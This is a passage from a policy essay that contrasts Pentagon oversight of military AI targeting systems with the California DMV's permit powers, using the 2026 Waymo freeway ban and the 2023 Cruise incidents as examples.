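Some delay is also useful. In 2017 nobody knew how to verify a neural network properly, so setting a passing standard might have been premature. But this doesn't justify the whole delay, because the Pentagon could have required trials in each new landscape without solving the general problem of verification.

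Accepting a known risk can also be sensible, as it arguably was with Maven's first software. A considered decision requires someone to estimate the failure rate, state where it applies and take responsibility for accepting it. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, Israel's military at least estimated the failure rate, however objectionable its conclusion. In the Minab case, nothing public shows that anyone estimated how many of the old target records were wrong.

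### California's bar on Waymo

A civilian regulator acted much faster in November 2026. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

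The DMV took six days to impose the full ban, but it had already responded to the problem before. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman who referred to earlier restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. Counting from that date, the full ban took almost six months, about as long as Congress took to respond to the testing cuts.

The DMV could act quickly because it already had the legal power. California has required permits for driverless cars since a 2012 law first allowed them on public roads. The DMV imposed the freeway ban by modifying Waymo's permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

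Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a self-driving car company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the difficulty this caused. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

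The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a wider choice of penalties. Waymo's cars still run on ordinary California streets, where the DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. These powers suit brittle software because a regulator can keep it out of the conditions where it fails and allow it elsewhere.

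The legal grounds for acting also helped. An "imminent hazard" is one of them, so the DMV did not have to wait for a death. The DMV can also revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes. This gives the DMV flexibility, but a company may find it hard to predict what would make it lose a permit.

Waymo must now show that it has corrected the problem before its cars can return to the freeway, but the Pentagon's testing office has no comparable power over weapons.

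The failures in California were also easy to see because they happened on public roads, and a video of the second spread on social media. The DMV does not buy Waymo's cars or depend on them. A pause costs the company money, and passengers can take another route, but withdrawing a weapon during a war may lead to deaths.

Even so, California's quick decision relied on rules that took years to put in place. The DMV published the first draft in August 2024, a year after the trouble with Cruise, and adopted the rules 20 months later. It then used them to bar Waymo from the freeways within seven months.
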